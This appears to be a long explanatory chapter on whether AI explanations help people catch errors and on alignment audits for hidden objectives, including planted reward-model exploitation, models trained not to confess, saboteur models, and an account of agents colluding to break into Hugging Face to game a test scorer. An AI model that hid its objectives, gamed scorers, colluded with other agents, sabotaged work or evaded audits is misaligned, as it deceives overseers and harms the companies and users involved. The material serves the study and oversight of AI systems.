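The overall figures combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Lack of motivation probably doesn't explain this, since the workers earned more for correct answers. On book reviews, however, the explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, which may have taught them to be wary of it.

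### Seeing the model itself

Using readable models, as Rudin proposes, avoids unfaithful explanations, but people still have to notice when a readable model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The model used either two or eight features, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The apartments and the rounded predictions were the same in nearly every case, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

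People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because the model's estimates were better than their own.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was much too high. People who were shown the model's weights could see this figure, yet their own estimates stayed closer to the model's than those of people who weren't shown the weights. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

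The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the researchers flagged the unusual apartments with a note, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

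These participants were members of the public with a few minutes per task. Experts who study a model at length may do better, as Caruana and colleagues did when they recognised the false asthma rule. But Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) found in *Interpreting Interpretability* that data scientists also miss faults. They gave 11 data scientists an income data set, a trained model, and graphs of the model from either SHAP or a GAM. The task contained six problems of a kind data scientists meet in their work. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as can happen when software fills in missing ages with the average.

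Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, although their confidence that they understood the graphs averaged 5.6 out of 7. Only four of the 11 questioned the graph's spike at age 38. One who accepted it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw graphs with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This made them less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less likely to call it ready for use. Only 18.3% of all participants rated its readiness low. People who used the GAM read its graphs more accurately and with less mental effort than those who used SHAP, which is a point in favour of readable models.

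### Recent reviews and experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies in which people chose between given options. It measures effects in standard deviations, so if people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

AI advice with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but most of that benefit came from the advice. Adding explanations to the advice improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), or about one percentage point in the example.

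Even 0.09 may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals (changes to the input that would alter the output) did not differ significantly from one another. Haag measured only accuracy, so the small gain may come partly from people accepting all advice more often.

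Reviews of medical studies report more favourable results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and had positive effects on diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies. But the first figure doesn't show whether the extra trust was in the right outputs. The second gives every study equal weight regardless of size or quality, and in some of them the benefit may come from the AI's advice rather than its explanations. For example, clinicians' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when they received AI assistance that included heatmaps, but this doesn't show how much the heatmaps contributed.

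*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* concludes that clinicians' performance drops substantially when the AI is wrong, and that they often can't reliably tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones. Explanations often increased trust in very accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, as they should if trust in a system as a whole is to match its accuracy. But they sometimes led clinicians to accept more wrong recommendations.

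Some results for single outputs are better too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that deliberately gave clinicians both right and wrong recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. The same review found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies, though three of the 11 also reported problems such as over-reliance.

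Users of language models face the same problem, because these models usually give arguments for their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an invented model called Theta. The researchers varied whether each answer was correct, whether it included an explanation, and whether it linked to sources.

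Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied less on those answers.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose even though the explanation did not make them more accurate. The published statistics suggest a sample of about 27 people, so this result alone cannot rule out a modest benefit from explanations.

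As of 2026, the evidence suggests that adding an explanation to an AI's answer only slightly improves people's accuracy on average and can make them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Results vary between tasks, perhaps because some explanations make an answer easier to check.

### Helping people catch errors

People are more likely to check an answer when checking is quick. Suppose a user loses ten minutes by acting on a wrong answer, and the model is wrong 20% of the time. A check that catches every error saves two minutes per answer on average, so it is worth doing if it takes one minute but not if it takes five.

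This could explain why sources helped the users of Theta. Someone who opens a link can compare the answer with independent evidence, whereas the explanation is only the model's own argument. Anyone can also recognize the mistake when an explanation shows that a model labeled an animal a wolf because of snow in the picture. But if a heatmap highlights a lesion on an X-ray, the doctor still has to work out whether the lesion is cancer. The heatmap makes it easy to detect reliance on an irrelevant part of the picture, but helps little with other errors.

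A contrastive explanation says why the model chose one answer instead of another. Bansal and colleagues tried a simple version that highlighted the evidence for both possible answers. In their pilot study, this led to less over-reliance than highlighting only the evidence for the recommended answer. They then tried showing the evidence for both answers only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

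Showing people how uncertain a model's answers are can also help them decide which ones to check. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* argues that clinicians need this uncertainty as much as the prediction itself. The people who did so well on beer reviews saw the AI's confidence, but no group saw recommendations without it, so the experiment can't show how much the confidence figures helped. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence significantly increased reliance, while written explanations did not significantly improve calibration. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence was a weak predictor of whether people changed their answers, and its effect depended heavily on the quality of the explanation.

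The stated confidence must also be accurate. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's confidence scores using more data of the same kind, and a distribution shift can make such a correction wrong. For example, a network that classifies stars by their location may be very confident about a star in the wrong corner.

The same explanation can affect people differently. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low, explanations of individual predictions reduced over-reliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among people who do. Developers therefore need to test explanations on their intended users, including in cases where the model is wrong.

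### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act deals with explanations in three articles. Articles 13 and 14 apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

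Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover, among other things, the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Much of this information comes from testing, and it helps a hospital decide what to rely on a system for. Article 13 requires information that helps to explain outputs only where this is applicable, and it doesn't prescribe heatmaps or any other method. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* goes further than Article 13 in claiming that the Act will require every clinical AI system to explain its reasoning to users.

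Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. This aim is close to calibrated reliance. The experiments suggest that a provider can't achieve it just by showing explanations, and would need to check whether the people overseeing the system catch its errors.

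Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, someone refused a loan might discover that the bank used the wrong income figure, and challenge the refusal. Such an explanation is useful even if it doesn't make anyone's decisions more accurate, and a good test score can't replace it.

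It is less clear when people can use this right. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk duties, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the chapter with the postponed duties, so the right may have little practical effect before December 2027.

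## Can an audit find a model's objective?

People who oversee an AI model usually see its outputs one at a time, and each output may look acceptable even if the model pursues something its developers didn't intend. An alignment audit investigates the model as a whole for hidden or unintended objectives and behaviours. Anthropic, for example, audits its new models before releasing them.

Nobody knows the true objective of an ordinary model, so auditing one doesn't show how good the auditors are. Researchers therefore test audits with auditing games, in which one group plants an objective in a model and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it.

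### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game with a version of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku that had a planted objective. The objective concerned how developers train chatbots. They often score a chatbot's answers with a reward model, a second AI trained to imitate human judgements. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can earn high scores by exploiting them.

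The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even for an omelette. They then planted the objective as follows:

1. They trained the model on documents stating that reward models make these 52 mistakes.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes.
3. They tested whether it also exploited the other five, as well as new mistakes that they introduced only during the test.

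The model exploited mistakes that it had never practised exploiting. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the model has learned they earn high scores, and a model that had only picked up 47 odd habits would have had no reason to adopt the other five. The researchers concluded that its objective was to get high scores from reward models. At first the model readily admitted this, so they also trained it to keep its objective secret.

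Four teams investigated the model, and three of them could also search a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team learned about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other bad behaviours with the same cause.

The teams chatted with the model and recorded its odd answers. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening words of an answer and let the model continue, and its continuations sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. Some teams used sparse autoencoders to see which concepts were active inside the model.

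All three teams with access to the training data found the model's objective, and the team without access failed. The decisive step was finding the few training documents about reward models. The teams could then get the list of 52 mistakes by reading these documents or by asking the model about the subject.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the autoencoder features that became active, and found one that responded to the documents about reward models. The researchers later found the documents just as well by putting the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. The search didn't examine the model, so the team's result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that autoencoders can extract a model's hidden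 knowledge.

The autoencoder did better when the auditor started from the strange behaviour. A search for documents similar to the chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes. But while the model was writing the recipe, features about the mistakes of reward models were active, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. This is good evidence about why the model did this, and neither the recipe nor the search could have provided it.

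The game shows that auditors can find a hidden objective under favourable conditions. A few training documents nearly stated the answer, and there may be no such documents for an objective that arises in ordinary training. Only one team lacked the data, so its failure could have had other causes. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams.

### Automated auditors

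It is hard to repeat an auditing game often enough to measure success rates, because expert auditors are scarce and a person who has played a game once already knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) presents AI agents that can audit instead. Researchers can start an agent from the same point many times, with and without a tool, and measure how much the tool helps.

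One agent played the game described above, using chat, searches of the training data and interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

Pooling helps less than one might expect. If each run succeeds independently with a probability of 0.13, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

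1 − 0.87ⁿ

which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. But someone still has to recognise which run is right, and the runs may all fail for the same reason.

A second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers specified, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. A third agent looked for any concerning behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel. Anthropic reports that this third agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

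The researchers used the auditing game both to develop the investigating agent and to test it, so the agent may do worse on other models. The agent also had trouble keeping track of a long investigation, which human auditors find easier, so a tool that helps the agent won't necessarily help people.

### AuditBench

One game with one hidden objective can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore turned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open language model from Meta, into 56 models with hidden behaviours. Some of the 14 behaviours they chose, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

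For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained two models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another two on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method for one model of each pair and a stronger method for the other. Before this step, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. They report that the stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

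The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one additional tool. At the end it named up to ten possible behaviours, and a run counted as successful if any of them was right. Each configuration ran 16 times on each model.

Black-box tools use only what a model writes, while white-box tools read or change its internal activations. Three of the black-box tools get the model to write something other than a normal answer. In text completion, the model continues a piece of plain text; in user sampling, it writes what the user might say next; and in prefilling, it continues an answer whose first words the auditor supplied. The researchers also made a scaffolded version of each tool, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts and the agent receives all the results.

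| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

The scaffolded tools did best partly because the models revealed more outside their usual role as an assistant. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. The auditing agent rarely noticed this by chatting with the model, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked there. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and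 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the weaker training against confession.

Without the helper model, the same tools did no better than chat. Text completion worked especially well on the document-trained models, because they had learned their behaviour from plain text. Its scaffolded version succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with weaker training against confession, and in 82.6% of runs on those with stronger training.

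White-box tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. For example, the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with activation oracles, models that describe another model's activations in words. But scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each reached 15.

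The white-box tools made the agent three to four percentage points worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training against confession. The average success rate was lowest, at 22.2%, on models that had also learned from conversations, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points on those models.

These results are disappointing for anyone who hopes that looking inside a model will reveal what it conceals in conversation. But several of the white-box tools read the model's activations on just 50 general prompts, so they could easily have missed behaviours that appear only in particular contexts. An auditor who already suspected that a behaviour appeared in a certain context could choose prompts to match.

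AuditBench also sets an easier task than the 2025 game in one respect, because the agent only has to name a behaviour. Someone who discovers that a model opposes AI regulation doesn't yet know what objective, if any, explains that opposition.

### From evidence to a right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by checking whether its output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test hardly helped the agent.

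The agent often didn't use these tools enough. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which had little to do with the planted behaviours. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it otherwise did, and in half of these runs it tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

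The agent also sometimes had the right evidence but missed what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation continued. Petri's summaries described this behavior, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

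Checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. Part of the gap may come from the limits of Haiku 4.5, and more capable agents may make better use of the same tools.

### Comparing a model with others

An auditor who sees thousands of active features doesn't know which are unusual. One remedy is to compare the model with its base, the version before the suspect training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents two ways to do this and tests them on AuditBench.

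One way subtracts the old weights from the new ones. A standard result in linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, breaks the difference into simple patterns ordered by size:

W_new − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each σ is the size of one pattern, and the vectors u and v give its directions. The method keeps only the largest pattern. If σ₁ is 5 and the only other pattern has size 0.5, the largest accounts for 25/25.25, or 99%, of the squared change. The method works if the planted behaviour is concentrated in that pattern.

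The other way, adversarial decoding, compares the two models' probabilities for each possible next word and amplifies the differences. If a word has a probability of 0.2% in the new model and 0.002% in the base, it will rarely appear in an ordinary answer, but the hundredfold difference makes it stand out.

Comparing the weights worked substantially better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but hardly better than the baseline on those trained on conversations. Adversarial decoding performed about as well, and it worked without the base model when a model with a safety prompt was used for comparison instead. Comparing a model with its base can reveal only what later training changed, so it would miss an objective the base already had.

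Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a model with several unrelated ones. They train one sparse autoencoder on four reference models together, which gives a shared list of 65,536 features called an atlas. For a new model, they fit only a linear map D that predicts its activations h from the strengths z of the atlas features on the same text. The part that the atlas can't predict is the residual:

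r = h − Dz

If h is (3, 4) and the atlas predicts (3, 1), the residual is (0, 3). A second, smaller autoencoder then looks for features in the residuals, where anything unique to the new model should appear.

Wu and Che planted three objectives in versions of two models, Mistral and Qwen: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's outdated theory of planetary motion, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, three for each model, a feature for the planted objective ranked first. On Mistral, the best matching feature ranked 12th with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and ninth with a crosscoder, an autoencoder trained on two models together. Suppressing the top features of the residual reduced the rate at which the models expressed the objective from 100% to zero and did not affect responses to control prompts.

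This test was easier than an auditing game. The ranking compared answers that expressed the objective with control answers that didn't, so the researchers already knew which prompts elicited it. The results show that the method can isolate the internal cause of a behaviour, but not that an auditor who suspects nothing would find that cause.

The atlas also pointed to something Wu and Che had not planted. In discussions of politics, the original Qwen model had unusual features for emergency powers, restrictions on the media and arguments that put public order before individual rights. When these features were suppressed, the model used such arguments in 42% of its answers on social issues, down from 100%. Suppressing them had essentially no effect on 100 prompts about subjects such as mathematics and cooking.

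Nobody knows the right answer in this case. The features are unusual only in comparison with four models from Western developers, and they might look normal against a different set of reference models. An undesirable objective that all the reference models shared would not stand out.

### A blind test of a developer's audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic uses on its own models. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions had no such training. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge the five models.

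He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to harm the company at over 97%, and the chance for each harmless model at under 50%. Petri's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri almost always identified the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but left these cases out of its overall report.

An average score can hide sabotage in a few transcripts. If ten of the 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage instead of 2, the average rises by 80/2,100, or about 0.04 points, and ordinary misbehaviour in the other transcripts can easily produce a larger difference. The auditor found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

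Five models are too few to establish how reliable the audit is. It caught all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models. But if we treat the five as a random sample and apply the same 95% limit as in the section on testing, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% and the false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

The game was harder than a real audit in one way, because the harmless versions misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases, so the saboteurs stood out less. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and they sometimes stated in their reasoning that they wanted to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues therefore claim only that the audit can catch a model that sabotages openly.

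### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Nobody had planted a motive in the agents, so investigators had to infer one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found during six days at OpenAI.

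The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in this way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

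METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Early on, the agents had found another way to work out the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for a legitimate solution. They hoped records of other test runs at Hugging Face would show how to get past the check.

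OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. Someone who knew the real scoring rules but not what the agents believed would have struggled to explain the attack. To infer an agent's objective from its behaviour, investigators also need to know what it believes.

METR had much better evidence than a list of actions. It had over 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with their raw chains of thought. Chains of thought can be incomplete, but this attack involved days of planning, which is probably hard to do without written reasoning. METR could also compare the agents' reasoning with what they told each other in their messages.

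This evidence explains what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face, but not what objective they had learned. An agent whose only objective was its own score should not have risked its own task to get information for others, as some did. But agents looking for volunteers approached those with little to lose, either because they had little budget left or because they believed they could no longer pass. METR also found a general inclination to help other agents. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had sometimes worked together in training, but METR did not investigate whether this was the cause.

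METR could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, so it couldn't test whether changing the situation changed their behaviour, as one can by moving the coin in CoinRun. It also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and METR cannot rule out that Sol was deliberately misleading.

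The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that such inquiries could take weeks or months.

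### How a developer judges its own models

Developers have to decide on a model's release before any such incident occurs. Anthropic publishes the results of its audits in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In July 2026, it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, scoring better than Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a variety of measures.

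The audit compares a model with earlier models. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the absolute scores mean little, because they depend on which prompts the auditors choose. So even if a model scores better than all earlier ones, its score doesn't show how likely it is to have a harmful objective.

Besides the audit, Anthropic's assessments use reports from people who try the model early, automatic monitoring of its use inside the company, and a review of its training data. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic added sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and attribution graphs. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal states suggested it knew these actions were wrong. Someone who saw only the actions could have taken them for mistakes.

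Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues that experience with earlier models and the incentives in training make a dangerous objective unlikely to begin with, that the alignment assessment found none, and that the model could not have undermined that assessment. If it could have, a good result would be much weaker evidence.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of the card's conclusions about this later model are too confident. Monitoring written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down, the card underestimates how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and the AI systems that judge the model come largely from the same family, so they may share its blind spots. The critic praises the card's thoroughness and does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

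### What a clean audit is worth

The earlier calculation for a clean scan used only the chance p of a hidden objective beforehand and the detection rate d. If an audit also raises a false alarm about a harmless model with probability f, the chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose p is 5% and f is 10%. With a detection rate of 58%, like that of AuditBench's best tool, a clean audit lowers the chance from 5% to 2.4%. With a rate of 22%, the average for AuditBench's hardest models, it lowers the chance only to 4.4%. A warning raises the chance to 23% at the higher detection rate and 10% at the lower one, so most warnings would be false alarms.

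None of these three numbers is known for a real model. Nobody has a collection of ordinary models with known objectives from which to estimate p. AuditBench measures only detection, because all 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour and the agent's task is to find it. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to decide when to stop looking.

Different methods can find different behaviours. Across the four versions of each model in AuditBench, the agent identified a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 17 of 64 runs with chat and 41 with Petri's transcripts. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, the agent succeeded in 60 runs with chat and 37 with Petri's transcripts.

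Objectives that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones, partly because planting usually involves a short period of training on one narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small part of the model in an easily readable way, whereas an objective that develops gradually over the whole of training may be more diffuse. Ordinary objectives could also be easier to find, because researchers trained many of the models with planted objectives not to confess, and an ordinary model may have no such training. Even among planted behaviours, the success of audits depended heavily on how researchers had planted them, so there is little reason to assume that a success rate measured on one kind of model holds for another.

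Auditors also assume that the model behaves as it would in real use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates and did not always say so. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed that model's internal representations of being in a test. The model became modestly more likely to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other results changed little. Recognising tests therefore seems to have made the audit of Opus 4.6 somewhat too favourable. Auditors have to measure this effect again for each new model. The saboteurs in Anthropic's blind test were not trained to recognise audits, so their detection doesn't show how well the method works on models that recognise audits.
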